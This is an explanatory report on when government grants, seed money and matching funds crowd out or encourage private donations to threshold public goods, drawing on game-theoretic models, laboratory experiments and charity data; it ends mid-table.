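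An Austrian field experiment is closer to an external subsidy, because the seed money came from a government agency that funds innovation. *An experimental evaluation of gender differences in responses to major donor funding* (2024) reports that women who learned of the seed were about 50 percent more likely to show interest in contributing than women in the control group, and about 35 percent more likely than women who were offered a form of matching grant. Men's interest did not differ significantly between the groups. In a later survey, women associated the seed with a high-quality organisation that was likely to reach its funding goal and carry out its plans. Interest does not always lead to a gift, but these women did treat public money as good news about a project.

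A signal could even prevent the museum's collapse. Chen and colleagues assume that residents already know what the museum is worth to them, so they learn nothing from the foundation's donation. Suppose instead that they infer from its 2 units that the museum is better than they thought. If this raises their reward level by 10 percent, from 4/11 to 0.4, a museum with 10 units is worth 4 to each resident, the same as a collection. With any larger increase, there is an equilibrium in which two residents give, both gain, and the museum opens. But residents have to learn something new from the foundation's choice. A grant that every museum receives automatically would make a gift unnecessary without giving residents any reason to value the museum more.

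## Which outcome will a group settle on, and how does a subsidy change that?

A subsidy can remove an equilibrium, as the foundation's 2 units did in the museum example, or it can leave several equilibria in place and change which one the group is likely to reach. In the museum example, the residents probably would not have reached the equilibrium that the subsidy removed.

### How fragile was the lost outcome?

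Without the foundation's donation, a resident who gives her collection gets 4.36 units if both of the others give and nothing if they do not. She can have 4 units for certain by keeping it. If she thinks that each of the others will give with probability *p*, independently, giving pays only if

$$\tfrac{48}{11}\,p^2\ge 4,$$

which means that *p* must be at least 0.957.

There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that the residents choose at random with fixed probabilities. If all three gave with probability 0.957, none could gain by changing her own behaviour. This equilibrium is unstable because if the residents became slightly less confident in each other, each would do better to keep her collection, and confidence would fall further until nobody gave. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a group ends up there. Measured by *p*, the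 basin of everyone giving covers about 4 percent of the range from 0 to 1, and the basin of nobody giving covers the rest.

Real groups also struggle in such conditions, as two of Cadsby and Maynes's three groups did with a high threshold and no refund. A harmful subsidy may therefore often remove an outcome that few groups would have reached. Groups that already reach that outcome, for example because their members have met, promised to give and trust each other, have the most to lose.

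By the same reasoning, some donations can discourage residents from giving even though they leave a cooperative equilibrium in place. If the foundation gives 4 units, it is an equilibrium for two residents to give while the third keeps her collection. But suppose the residents cannot agree on who that is, and each gives with the same probability. Whatever that probability is, a resident who gave would lose at least 1.38 units on average, because the others would too often give too little or more than enough.

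### A subsidy that makes giving easier to start

When the reward is fixed, a subsidy never removes every cooperative equilibrium, but it changes how a group can reach one. Suppose three people can each pay 1 towards a project worth 3 to each of them. At first the project needs all three payments. Then an outsider covers one payment, so any two of the people are enough.

| | Project needs three payments | Project needs two payments |
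|---|---|---|
| Paying is worthwhile if each of the others pays with probability | above 0.577 | between 0.211 and 0.789 |
| Successful equilibria without chance | all three pay | any two pay (three versions) |
| Best equilibrium in which all behave alike | all three pay | each pays with probability 0.789 |
| Chance of success in that equilibrium | 100% | 88.5% |
| Average gain per person in that equilibrium | 2 | 1.87 |

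The figures in the first row come from the chance of being pivotal. When three payments are needed, a person is pivotal if both others pay, which has probability *p*². When two are needed, she is pivotal if exactly one of the others pays, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In both cases, paying is worthwhile if this chance is at least one third.

The subsidy makes giving easier to start. Before it, a person would give only if they thought each of the others was more likely than not to give, and now a 22 percent chance is enough. Nöldeke and Peña point out that in standard models of evolution, the larger of two mixed equilibria is stable and the smaller is not. So if successful behaviour spreads through a population in which groups form at random, giving takes hold whenever more than 21 percent of people start out as givers, compared with more than 58 percent before the subsidy.

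But with the subsidy, the group has to decide which member does not pay. If the members can agree, the two who pay gain 2 each, as before, and the third gains 3. If they cannot, the project fails 11.5 percent of the time, and all three pay 49 percent of the time, although two would be enough. In that case, the subsidy helps a group in which nobody was contributing but slightly harms one in which everybody was.

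### Who is spared?

In larger groups, this problem can use up nearly all the benefit of a subsidy. Consider again the village of ten households, where each can give 100 coins or nothing and the well costs 600. The next table uses Nöldeke and Peña's formula to find the best equilibrium in which all households give with the same probability, for a well worth 250 coins to each household and for one worth 500:

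| Subsidy | Gifts the well still needs | Chance of success, well worth 250 | Chance of success, well worth 500 | Average total of gifts, well worth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 80% | 672 |
| 100 | 5 | 0% | 77% | 565 |
| 200 | 4 | 0% | 76% | 463 |
| 300 | 3 | 0% | 77% | 365 |
| 400 | 2 | 0% | 79% | 267 |
| 500 | 1 | 64% | 83% | 164 |

For the less valuable well, a subsidy doesn't help until it is large enough that only one more gift is needed. For the more valuable one, each 100 coins of subsidy reduces gifts by about 100 coins and hardly changes the chance of success. This almost complete crowding out happens because households cannot tell who should give, so each gives less often when the target is smaller.

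Nöldeke and Peña prove that if the number of gifts needed stays the same, each member added to the group lowers both the chance of success and each member's expected gain in the best equilibrium of this kind. In one of their examples, the project needs six gifts and a gift costs a fifth of the benefit, as it does for the well worth 500 coins. The chance of success is about 80 percent with ten households and about 47 percent with 22. With 23 or more, nobody gives. Recruiting more potential donors can therefore make success less likely if they have no way to divide up the task.

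Their assumption that everybody behaves alike is strict. They adopt it to study groups whose members cannot assign roles, and they note that people who interact repeatedly can base their choices on what happened before. For example, in a village where the same families always pay for repairs, residents already know who will give.

Friendship can also determine which outcome a group settles on, under some conditions. Dufwenberg and Patel study people who want to repay kindness with kindness. This desire alone does not help, because a contribution beyond the number needed benefits nobody and so is not a kindness. It starts to matter if the organiser returns any surplus to the contributors in equal shares, since an extra contributor then makes the project cheaper for the others.

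In one of their examples, a project needs two gifts from three people, two of whom are close friends, and givers get their money back if the total falls short. If one friend and the outsider are giving, the other friend wants to join to reduce her friend's share of the cost. In the only strict equilibrium, therefore, the two friends give and the outsider gives nothing. But if there is a second outsider, the two outsiders giving is also an equilibrium, so the group again has more than one possible outcome.

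A subsidy can also disturb an arrangement that works. Dufwenberg and Patel describe four people who all care strongly about repaying each other. If the project needs three gifts, the only strict equilibrium is for all four to give. If a subsidy lowers the requirement to two, there are also equilibria in which only three give, and any of the four could be the one who doesn't. The project still succeeds in all of these cases, so the harm is small.

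### If people adjust to each other over time

So far, everyone has decided at the same time. In *Evolution in Teams*, Myatt and Wallace (2003) instead let one randomly chosen person at a time reconsider after seeing what the others are doing. If enough people are already giving, the project goes ahead. If the group is two or more gifts short, giving dies out. If it is exactly one short, the outcome depends on who reconsiders first, because someone who is not giving would complete the project, while someone who is giving would stop.

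Suppose the well needs gifts from six of the ten households and five are giving. The village then has an even chance of getting its well. A subsidy of 200 coins lowers the requirement to four gifts, so one of the five withdraws and the well gets built. The foundation's donation of 2 units has the opposite effect on the museum, because three residents who are all giving, and would have continued without it, withdraw one after another.

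People do not always make the choice that is best for them on average, because their costs and circumstances vary. Myatt and Wallace add this variation to the model, so that a group occasionally moves from one equilibrium to another. As the variation becomes very small, the group in the long run spends almost all its time in one kind of equilibrium. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *When does one bad apple spoil the barrel?*, identify this kind for projects that need a given number of volunteers.

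The answer is simplest in a model where people are less likely to make a mistake the more they would lose by it. Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, show that if mistakes follow a standard formula called logit, the group funds the project in the long run when one person's benefit exceeds the total gifts needed. Without a subsidy, the well needs 600 coins in gifts but is worth only 250 to each household, so the village ends up without one. A subsidy of 400 coins reduces the gifts needed to 200, so the village ends up with a well.

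This is much like Andreoni's test for seed money, which is whether one person would pay the whole remainder. Here, though, no household in the village can give 200 coins, so nobody giving is still an equilibrium, but it does not last. The prediction also differs from the table for households that all behave alike, where a subsidy of 400 coins does nothing for the less valuable well. When households can see who is giving and respond one at a time, they do not need to agree in advance on who is spared from giving.

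The size of the subsidy that is needed depends on how people make mistakes. In *Evolution in Teams*, a household's costs and net gains vary according to a normal distribution. Starting from nothing, all but the last of the necessary givers have to give against their usual interest, while a single giver who withdraws can end the project. If a project needs *k* gifts, each costs *c*, success is worth *v* to each person, and costs and net gains vary equally, the probabilities in the model favour success when

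$$v-c>c\sqrt{k-1}.$$

For the well worth 250 coins, this holds for up to three gifts, so a subsidy of 300 coins is enough instead of 400.

The museum fails in the long run under both rules, even without the foundation. Under the logit rule, so does every project in Chen and colleagues' model whose members have the same reward level and get no subsidy. The reward level is below 1, so one member's benefit is always less than the total that members give. A subsidy to such a project can only remove an outcome that would not have lasted.

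That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it may hold only after a very long time. Myatt and Wallace acknowledge that when mistakes are rare, a group may take so long to move between equilibria that its starting point matters more. A museum whose donors would have kept giving for thirty years still loses donations if a subsidy makes them stop this year.

### When the same subsidy raises or lowers gifts

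Under the logit rule, one subsidy can also have opposite effects on two projects. In an example from Myatt and Wallace, four people can give any amount, each unit costs its giver 0.5, and the project is worth the square root of its total funding to each of them. Without a threshold, they give 1 unit in total, because further units are worth less than 0.5 to the person who gives them. People give more if the organiser sets a threshold below which the project yields nothing. The highest threshold that can work in the long run is 4 units, where one person's benefit and the total cost of the gifts are both 2.

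Suppose an outsider then adds 2 units, which count towards the threshold:

| Threshold | Gifts without the subsidy | Gifts with a subsidy of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 |

With a threshold of 3, the group would have succeeded without help, so the subsidy just replaces gifts. With a threshold of 6, the gifts would cost 3 in total, more than the 2.45 that the project is worth to each person, so nobody gives in the long run. The subsidy reduces the cost to 2, and people start giving. A funder deciding on a subsidy would want to know whether the group is likely to succeed without one.

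Myatt and Wallace (2009), in *Evolution, teamwork, and collective action*, conclude that the best design for a project usually includes a threshold below which the project yields nothing, even though this makes failure possible. If the organiser has chosen this threshold well, a subsidy that counts towards it partly defeats the threshold's purpose.

A group with more members than it needs faces a further risk. In *Evolution in Teams*, a single person with higher costs can make a successful group fail, even though she would seldom give, because she may at some point replace a more reliable giver and then stop. *When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel?* (2006), the working paper behind the 2008 article, suggests that open-source software projects may have reason to limit who can contribute. Like a larger pool of contributors, a subsidy leaves the group with more members than it needs, so it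 has a similar drawback.

If the subsidy is so large that only one more gift is needed, the person who gives may not be the one with the lowest cost of giving. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, find that the long-run giver may have fairly high costs, as long as her behaviour is stable.

### If people are unsure what the project is worth

Another approach assumes that people have slightly different information, rather than that they make mistakes. It began with the global games of Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in which each player has only an imprecise private estimate of the payoffs.

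Suppose Hume's two neighbours can drain their meadow only if both work. The work costs each of them 100 coins, and the drained meadow is worth 150 coins to each. If both know this exactly, both working is an equilibrium, and so is neither working. Now suppose the benefit of taking part varies and each neighbour has only an estimate of it. A neighbour with a very high estimate would work whatever the other did. A neighbour with a slightly lower estimate thinks the other may well have a very high one, so she works too. The same reasoning then applies to lower and lower estimates, and a similar argument for not working starts from very low estimates and moves up. The two arguments meet at a single cut-off, above which a neighbour works and below which she does not.

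A neighbour whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, so she chooses as if the other had a 50 percent chance of working. When two people each choose between two actions and both want to match the other, the equilibrium in which each person's action is the best choice if the other is equally likely to take either action is called risk dominant. Here, a 50 percent chance of 150 coins is worth 75 coins, less than the 100 coins the work costs, so neither neighbour works.

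Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, uses this result to design subsidies for the people who take part rather than for the project. The usual approach would be to pay one neighbour the full 100 coins, so that she works in any case and the other has reason to join her. In Heijmans's model, paying each neighbour slightly more than 25 coins, the difference between 100 and 75, is enough. Each payment works partly because the other neighbour knows about it and so expects more cooperation.

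For the three museum residents, the matching belief is that zero, one or two of the others are equally likely to give. A gift then brings an average benefit of 1.45 units, so the foundation would have to pay each giver about 2.55 units, or 7.64 in all. This is a lot for a museum with 12 units, and it confirms that the equilibrium with three givers is fragile. But unlike a donation to the museum, these payments do not make any collection unnecessary.

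Heijmans assumes the funder does not know in advance whether the project is worth doing. This uncertainty is a reason to keep payments small, because large ones would also get people to join bad projects. In a 2012 model by Sakovics and Steiner, where the funder does know, the best policy is to pay some people in full and others nothing. Heijmans also assumes that taking part becomes more attractive as more people do so. This is true of the museum before the foundation's donation, but not of the village well, where a seventh gift is wasted.

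*A Coordination Game Model of Charitable Giving and Seed Money Effect* (Hatsumi, 2009) applies global games to large fundraising campaigns. Donors do not know how much others value the project, so each uses her own valuation as a guide to theirs. Seed money lowers the sum the public must raise, which makes success more likely and leads people with slightly lower valuations to give.

Suppose a project needs 20 coins per potential donor. People's valuations of the project are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 coins and a standard deviation of 20. Anyone who contributes gives half of what the project is worth to her, so she contributes only if she thinks it is more likely than not to succeed.

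| Seed per potential donor | Share who give | Gifts per potential donor | Average gift per giver | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 16.5 | 39 | fails |
| 2 | 58% | 21.3 | 37 | succeeds |
| 4 | 73% | 25.1 | 35 | succeeds |

In the example, gifts rise steadily with the seed, as they did in List and Lucking-Reiley's Florida campaign. The average gift rose in Florida but falls in the example, because the additional givers value the project less.

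The larger limitation is that Hatsumi's donors have no reason to free ride. When the project succeeds, they are happier having given, either because of warm glow or because only givers can use what the project provides. So a subsidy can't reduce contributions by making a gift unnecessary, since nobody gives in order to be pivotal. The result has little bearing on a museum that everyone can visit and whose donors get no pleasure from giving.

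### How real groups coordinate

People who cannot talk seem to behave somewhat like the three people with a mixed strategy. In the mixed equilibrium with two payments needed, 55 percent of successful groups pay more than necessary. The share was similar among the groups that could not talk in the experiment by van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes. The similarity is loose because the experiment used larger groups and different payoffs, but one would expect wasted contributions when nobody knows who does not need to pay.

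Amir, Hoter and Koren (2025), in *Strategic Behavior in Crowdfunding*, ran an online experiment to test how the size of the threshold affects people's willingness to join. They recruited 1,368 people, including 168 for a pilot study. In the crowdfunding version, participants in groups of 5 or 25 each saw one ball drawn from an urn and could then invest 84 units of an experimental currency in a bet on the main colour of the urn's balls. If enough of the group invested, investors doubled their money when the bet was right and lost it when it was wrong. If too few invested, everyone kept their money.

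About 3 percent of people whose ball favoured the bet stayed out when it required half of the group to invest, compared with about 10 percent when it required 80 percent. These estimates are for groups of five whose urns held only slightly more balls of one colour. Theory predicted the opposite, because a bet that needs more support should be safer. Amir and colleagues suspect that the higher requirement confused people or made the task seem more daunting.

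If so, a subsidy that reduces the number of contributors a project needs might encourage people to join even when a failed project would cost them nothing. But only investors could profit from the bet, so participants could not free ride on each other. The experiment therefore cannot show how many people would hold back because a lower threshold made their contribution unnecessary. Participants also made only one decision, typically in about three minutes, so they could not learn from what their group did.

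## What happens to contributions when outsiders pay, in experiments and in practice?

The closest laboratory test of a subsidy, *Private vs Public incentives* (D’Alessandro, Giannetti and Guarnieri, 2018), used a project much like the village well. The experiment, at the University of Pisa, put 150 people into groups of six. Each person had €5 and could give €1 or nothing. If at least four gave, all six received €3. If fewer did, the givers lost their euro.

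Each group played two rounds and had outside help in one, some groups in the first round and others in the second. For some groups, the experimenters put €2 into the project, so two gifts were enough. For others, they gave 50 cents back to every giver, and the project still needed four gifts.

In theory, the €2 should replace two gifts. If the six cannot agree on who gives and each gives with the same probability, that probability falls from 66 to 33 percent in the best equilibrium. The chance of success falls only slightly, from 66 to 64 percent.

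| Outside help | When it came | Gave without help | Gave with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 for the project | second round | 71% | 50% |
| €2 for the project | first round | 80% | 93% |
| 50 cents back to each giver | second round | 79% | 81% |
| 50 cents back to each giver | first round | 67% | 79% |

When groups first received the €2 subsidy in the second round, the share of people who gave fell by 21 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. Each group lost 1.25 gifts on average, or about 62 cents for each euro of subsidy. But groups that started with the subsidy gave more with it than after losing it, a difference that was only weakly significant. With both orders combined, 74 percent gave without the subsidy and 67 percent with it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

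In the first round, 93 percent of people with the €2 subsidy gave, compared with 75 percent of those without it, which suggests that the subsidy encourages giving. The comparison is imperfect because some people in the group without the subsidy had already played four practice rounds. Still, people may react less to the subsidy itself than to learning that a target they have just faced has become easier.

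In the study by D’Alessandro and colleagues, average funding still rose from €4.25 to €5 in the groups whose gifts fell, because the subsidy was larger than the drop in gifts. The study does not report how many groups succeeded, but if people had chosen independently at the observed rates, about 76 percent of these groups would have succeeded without the subsidy and 89 percent with it.

After each round, the participants guessed how many people in their group had given. When the subsidy came second, the average guess fell from 4.4 to 3.4, and D'Alessandro and colleagues attribute about 70 percent of the fall in giving to these lower expectations. But the guesses came after the choices, so people who had kept their euro may just have assumed that others had done the same. The effect of lower expectations also differs from the mechanism in the museum example. With only two gifts needed, a person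 who expects three others to give has no selfish reason to join them, and she would have more reason to give if she expected fewer gifts from others.

The experiment could not have produced the museum's collapse, because the reward was a fixed €3, three times the cost of a gift.

### A test of the collapse

No known experiment tests the collapse itself. *Crowdfunding public goods* (Ansink, Koetse and colleagues, 2017) reports a four-day online experiment that included seed money. But participants could choose among several threshold projects, so a gift that one project lost might have gone to another.

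A direct test needs a reward that grows with total funding and gifts that people cannot split. Suppose three people have 20 tokens each, the threshold is 42 tokens and the reward level is 0.4. The theory then predicts the following:

| Subsidy | Best equilibrium | Total funding | Each giver ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | three give | 60 | 24 |
| 1 | three give | 61 | 24.4 |
| 2 | nobody gives | 2 | – |
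| 20 | two give | 60 | 24 |

The most useful comparison is between subsidies of 1 and 2 tokens. With 1 token, two gifts bring the total to 41, so the project still needs all three people to give. With 2 tokens, two gifts are enough, but each giver would get back only 16.8 tokens for the 20 they gave. People would probably feel much the same about either subsidy. If giving fell sharply with 2 tokens but not with 1, the incentives would be the most likely explanation.

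The groups would have to be cooperating before the subsidy arrived. That is hard to arrange among strangers, because a person gains from giving only if they think each of the others is at least 91 percent likely to give. The experimenters would probably have to let people talk first. Because of the Pisa results, they would also want some groups to start with the subsidy. In a final version, people could split their tokens, and the theory predicts that the same 2 tokens would then do no harm.

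### A tax on the givers

In most laboratory experiments on crowding out, participants pay for the public contribution themselves. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) gave 108 economics students seven tokens each and put them in groups of three. The project had no threshold. The payoffs used the same kind of formula as the village library's, so in equilibrium each student would give three tokens, although all would earn more if each gave six.

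In some sessions, Andreoni taxed each student two tokens and put the tokens into the project. According to the neutrality result, each student should then add only one token, and the total should stay the same. The students played 20 rounds, changing groups after every four.

Untaxed students gave 2.78 tokens on average, while students taxed two tokens contributed 3.35, including the tax. The tax therefore raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, so crowding out offset 71.5 percent of it. In the last round with each group, it offset 84 percent.

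Crowding out was incomplete partly because nobody could take back the tax. About 16 percent of untaxed choices were below two tokens, the least a taxed student could contribute. Raising those choices to two would add about 0.25 tokens to the untaxed average, closing almost half of the gap with the taxed average. In the last rounds with each group, the same change would close most of the gap.

But taxed students also contributed four or more tokens in 39 percent of choices, compared with 26 percent for untaxed students. Andreoni suggests that some people enjoy giving but hate being exploited, and feel safer when everyone has to put in at least two tokens. Two further versions that presented the choices differently produced averages of 3.35 and 3.50 tokens, so the layout of the payoff table does not seem to explain the result.

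For projects like the library, the experiment supports the prediction that public money raises the total, but by much less than the amount paid in. A group's total rose from about 8.3 tokens to 10.1 after a tax of six tokens. The experiment does not show what happens when a group falls just short of a minimum, because every token in this game improved the project.

### From the laboratory to real charities

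*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. In about two thirds of the estimates, private donations were lower where government support was higher. On average, an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in donations in experiments, but 6 cents more in nonexperimental data.

In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking report a fairly precise experimental average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents. They suggest several reasons why it does not carry over to charities. Laboratory groups are small, and the experimenter tells everyone exactly what the "government" has paid, whereas real donors know very little about the grants that charities receive.

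A recent survey supports that last point. *Key takeaways on the public perception of nonprofits* (Uchida, 2026) reports that fewer than one in three of the more than 1,500 American adults surveyed knew about the 2025 cuts in federal funding for charities. The residents in the museum example have to know much more than that. Each must know the size of the donation and the threshold, and see that one collection is no longer needed.

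But the field average may be misleading too. A natural disaster can increase both government grants and private gifts, which makes it look as if the grants had encouraged the gifts. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, describe an earlier study by Payne that tried to correct for this by using changes in a state's total payments to individuals to predict grants to charities. With this correction, measured crowding out rose from about zero to about 50 percent.

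Results also depend on what counts as government support. De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to show crowding out than studies of direct government spending. Support from central government was associated with higher donations. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lu, cited by de Wit and colleagues, found the strongest negative relationship between government support and donations among human services charities, and positive relationships in the arts and health care. De Wit and colleagues conclude that looking for a single crowding-out effect is not very useful.

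### Charities that won or narrowly missed a grant

A better way to study grants is to compare the charities that received them with similar applicants that did not. Andreoni, Payne and Smith did this in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (2014), using 5,071 applications to a programme funded by Britain's National Lottery. The programme made grants for large projects, usually new ones, and about 61 percent of the applicants succeeded. The median award was about £139,000.

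Committees scored the applications but did not follow the scores strictly, so some charities won grants with lower scores than others that the same committee rejected. Andreoni and colleagues treat many of these decisions as close to chance. They also checked that income trends before the decision did not differ between successful and unsuccessful charities.

Winning a grant raised a charity's total income by just over 20 percent on average in the years that followed. This includes the grant itself, so some crowding out is still possible. For charities with annual incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each pound of grant raised total income by almost exactly £1 over about five years, so other income did not change. For those with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million, each pound raised total income by £1.64, though the difference from £1 was only weakly significant.

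The results look less favourable when the comparison is limited to close decisions within the same committee. For charities with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million, each pound of grant raised total income by only 48 pence in about the first three years, which suggests substantial crowding out. Over the full period the estimate was £1.11, with a wide margin of error. For charities with incomes above £1 million, the grants were too small relative to income for the study to show much about their effect.

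Andreoni and colleagues think the grants may have worked like seed money, since the grants often paid for a distinct new activity. If so, this is evidence that outside money can bring in other funds when a project has a fixed cost to cover. But the data cover only each charity's total income, so we can't tell whether a charity gained money for one activity while losing gifts for another.

IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes a study of individual American donors between 1989 and 2009. In states that used lottery revenue for education, private gifts to education fell by 8 percent. The fall was partly due to advertising of the lottery's contribution, which suggests that donors give less when they are told about outside money.

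Donors may have been responding to money that schools never received. Andreoni and colleagues cite research by Jones, who found that education lotteries raised revenue but did not significantly increase spending on education. A state can use lottery revenue to replace money it would have spent anyway. Gifts may then fall even though the schools are no better funded, which could reduce the schools' total income. This loss could occur without any threshold, because donors overestimated how much the outside money had added.

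### When charities stop asking

A grant can also reduce gifts because the charity puts less effort into asking for them. Andreoni and Payne studied the tax returns of more than 8,000 American charities between 1985 and 2002. They estimate that a $1,000 government grant reduces private donations by $727. In their preferred estimate, donors' own reactions account for none of that loss:

| Effect of a $1,000 grant | Amount |
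|---|---|
| Donors' direct response | +$45 |
| Gifts lost because the charity raises less | −$772 |
| Saving on fundraising | +$137 |
| Charity's overall gain, including the grant | +$410 |

Each dollar cut from fundraising therefore costs the charity more than $5 in gifts. Andreoni and Payne suggest that managers see fundraising as a necessary evil and would rather spend the effort on the charity's work. Watchdog groups also criticise charities that spend heavily on fundraising.

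The split between the two causes is less certain than the overall loss. When Andreoni and Payne leave out some types of organisation, donors' own reactions account for up to 30 percent of crowding out. The estimates also depend on statistical methods for separating the effect of a grant from that of other events. An earlier paper by the same economists also found that grants reduce fundraising, with a $1,000 grant reducing it by $265 at arts organisations and by $54 at social service organisations.

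This can happen even when no giver is pivotal. In the museum example, the residents all know about the project and decide not to give, whereas these donors may never receive a fundraising letter. A museum that stopped fundraising after a grant could still lose gifts it needed.

Some evidence suggests that donors consider whether a charity needs them. IZA World of Labor describes a study of the 1986 US tax reform, which changed the cost of giving for many people. When giving became more expensive, donors cut their gifts more sharply if the charity seemed well funded from other sources. They apparently saw their gifts as dispensable. The residents in the museum example reasoned similarly, but these donors reduced their gifts rather than stopping them.

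### When governments take the money away

In 2025, the US government cut its support for many charities. If grants crowd out gifts, gifts should rise when the grants end.

After Congress withdrew about $550 million a year from public broadcasting in July 2025, total yearly contributions grew by about $70 million, according to New York Times figures cited in AlterNet's *'Need this level of support'*. That is about 13 cents for each dollar lost. At the average rate found in experiments, donors would have replaced 64 cents of each dollar.

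Individual stations differed widely. South Dakota Public Broadcasting raised a record $8 million, and its fundraising chief spoke of "white-hot rage-giving" (Folkenflik, 2026, *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*). WNIN in Indiana lost about $1.5 million in state and federal money, roughly half its budget. Its members gave slightly more than $1 million, about 40 percent more than usual, but the increase replaced only about a fifth of the loss. The station also laid off 20 percent of its staff and received emergency grants, and expected to end the year with a surplus.

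Paula Kerger, who runs the public television network PBS, told an audience that the network exists because of its viewers, and that "until this year, people didn't quite fully realize what that means". Her remark suggests that people discovered their gifts were needed. But many were also angry about the cuts, and stations asked for help more urgently. The increase in giving may not last. The president of KCRW in Los Angeles told Folkenflik that giving was starting to return to its earlier level.

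PBS reported that private donors had raised more than $125 million to keep some programmes going after cuts in foreign aid. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, called the response "important but modest" compared with billions of dollars in cuts.

In a survey of just over 2,000 people in Britain and Germany, those who read about cuts in government aid were less motivated to give. Bond's *How government aid cuts influence generosity in the UK and Germany* (2026) suggests people took the cuts as a sign that aid was no longer a priority. They also thought individual donors had less responsibility for filling the gap than governments, companies or philanthropists. This is the opposite of crowding out, since less public money went with less willingness to give. But the survey measured attitudes and pledges, and people may act differently when a charity they know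 is about to close.

Donors may also have been unable to replace so much money. Government grants to American charities total at least $240 billion a year, more than twice what all foundations give, according to Axios' *Nonprofits say they are in a crisis* (2026). NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofits Say Foundation Funding Didn’t Meet Expectations in 2025, New Data Shows* reports that many charities that lost funding turned to other donors and still could not make up the difference. A low rate of replacement therefore does not prove that the earlier grants had displaced few gifts.

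Some of the new gifts may have been diverted from other charities. In George Mason University's *Nonprofit Trends and Impacts Study*, a national survey, a third of charities reported disruptions to government funding. Even charities that had never received public money said the cuts had made fundraising harder. A study that counted only gifts to the organisations that lost grants would overstate how much total giving had grown.

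### What an average can hide

Even perfect data on the museum could look like ordinary crowding out. Suppose five identical museums receive outside donations of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 units, and the residents of each reach the best equilibrium. The residents' gifts are then 12, 0, 8, 0 and 4 units. A straight line fitted to these figures would suggest that each unit donated displaces 0.8 units of gifts, close to what Andreoni and Payne found for real charities. The line would not show that two of the museums had closed because of their donations, or that a larger donation would have reopened them.

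An average could also hide rare collapses in giving. Suppose one grant in fifty reduces gifts by $6 per grant dollar, as the foundation's donation does, and the other forty-nine each increase gifts by 18 cents per dollar. If all the grants are the same size, gifts rise by an average of about 6 cents per dollar, which matches the figure De Wit and Bekkers report for studies outside the laboratory.

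This does not mean such collapses are happening. Most charities have no sharp funding threshold, and donors can give whatever amount they like. A food bank that raises less money hands out fewer meals but seldom has to close at once. The theory predicts no collapse here, so finding none among ordinary charities is weak evidence about whether collapses occur in the few projects that might fit the model.

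Those projects are also the most likely to be missing from the data. If a group gives up on a new hall because too few people pledge, there may be no tax return and no charity to study. Andreoni and Payne kept only organisations with at least three years of data, which is reasonable for measuring changes over time but excludes groups that failed at the start. The British lottery study also followed unsuccessful applicants. After adjusting for differences between charities, it found that those with a grant were about 27 percent less likely to stop reporting income at any given time, which suggests that grants may have helped them survive. But it followed whole charities, which can continue for many years after abandoning a project.

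An all-or-nothing crowdfunding site would have better data, since its records include campaigns that fail as well as those that succeed. An outside funder could measure the effect of a subsidy by choosing at random which campaigns to support, varying the amount, and counting how many reach their goal.

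## How can a funder help without removing the reason to give?

Residents stop giving to the museum because the foundation contributes its 2 units whatever they do. If one resident keeps her collection, the foundation's items help to open the museum without hers. A funder can avoid this by making its contribution depend on the residents' gifts. Matching funds are the most familiar way to do this. At a matching rate ρ of 0.5, the funder adds half a unit for every unit given.

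### What a match changes

If a group *S* gives under a match, total funding is (1 + ρ)*e*(*S*). Chen and colleagues find that the floor for this total is the same as with a fixed subsidy, but each member's ceiling rises from τ + $e_i$ to τ + (1 + ρ)$e_i$. A member who withdraws takes away both her gift and the match on it, so the project can be larger while her gift is still necessary.

A funder can therefore replace a fixed subsidy that works with a match that costs the same. Suppose a group keeps giving when the funder adds δ. If the funder instead offers a match at the rate δ/*e*(*S*) and everyone in the group gives, the match equals δ. Total funding is unchanged, so it still reaches the floor, and it stays below the ceiling because the match raises the ceiling. In the museum example, two residents give if the foundation donates 4 units, and they also give if it offers a match of 0.5,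 which costs the same 4 units.

The result holds only for match rates below a limit, which is 1.75 for the museum. Above that, each unit given adds more than 2.75 units to an open museum, which is worth more than 1 unit to the giver, so she gains by giving even if the museum would open without her. Suppose a funder wants to replace the donation of 8 units, which one resident tops up with her collection, with an equivalent match. Its rate would be 2, which is above the limit, so all three residents would give and the foundation would owe 24 units instead of 8.

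A match can also be cheaper than any fixed subsidy that works. In the example with a threshold of 11, where three members own 3 units each and have a reward level of 0.2, a fixed subsidy works only if the outsider pays all 11 units. A match of 2/3 turns the members' 9 units into 15 and costs the outsider 6. Each member gets back the 3 units she gave. If one member withdrew, the other two gifts and their match would come to 10 units, and the project would fail. A fixed subsidy of 6 units would not work, because the other two gifts would bring the total to 12 units, enough for the project to succeed without the third.

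But the members prefer the fixed subsidy. If the outsider pays for everything, each keeps her 3 units and gets another 2.2 from the project. With the match, each ends up with 3, the same as if there were no project. Their reward levels add up to only 0.6, so the project is worth less to them than it costs. The match, though cheaper, makes sense only for a funder who has some other reason to want the project.

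### Matches that do harm

In Chen and colleagues' example of a harmful match, the rate is 0.25. Two gifts and their match come to 10 units, so the museum could open without a third. But at 10 units, neither of the two givers would get her money's worth. The floor of 11 units and the raised ceiling give the result for every other rate below the limit of 1.75, above which everyone gives:

| Match rate | Residents who give | Foundation pays | Museum's total |
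|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to under 0.125 | 3 | 0 to under 1.5 | 12 to under 13.5, opens |
| 0.125 to under 0.375 | none | 0 | 0, stays shut |
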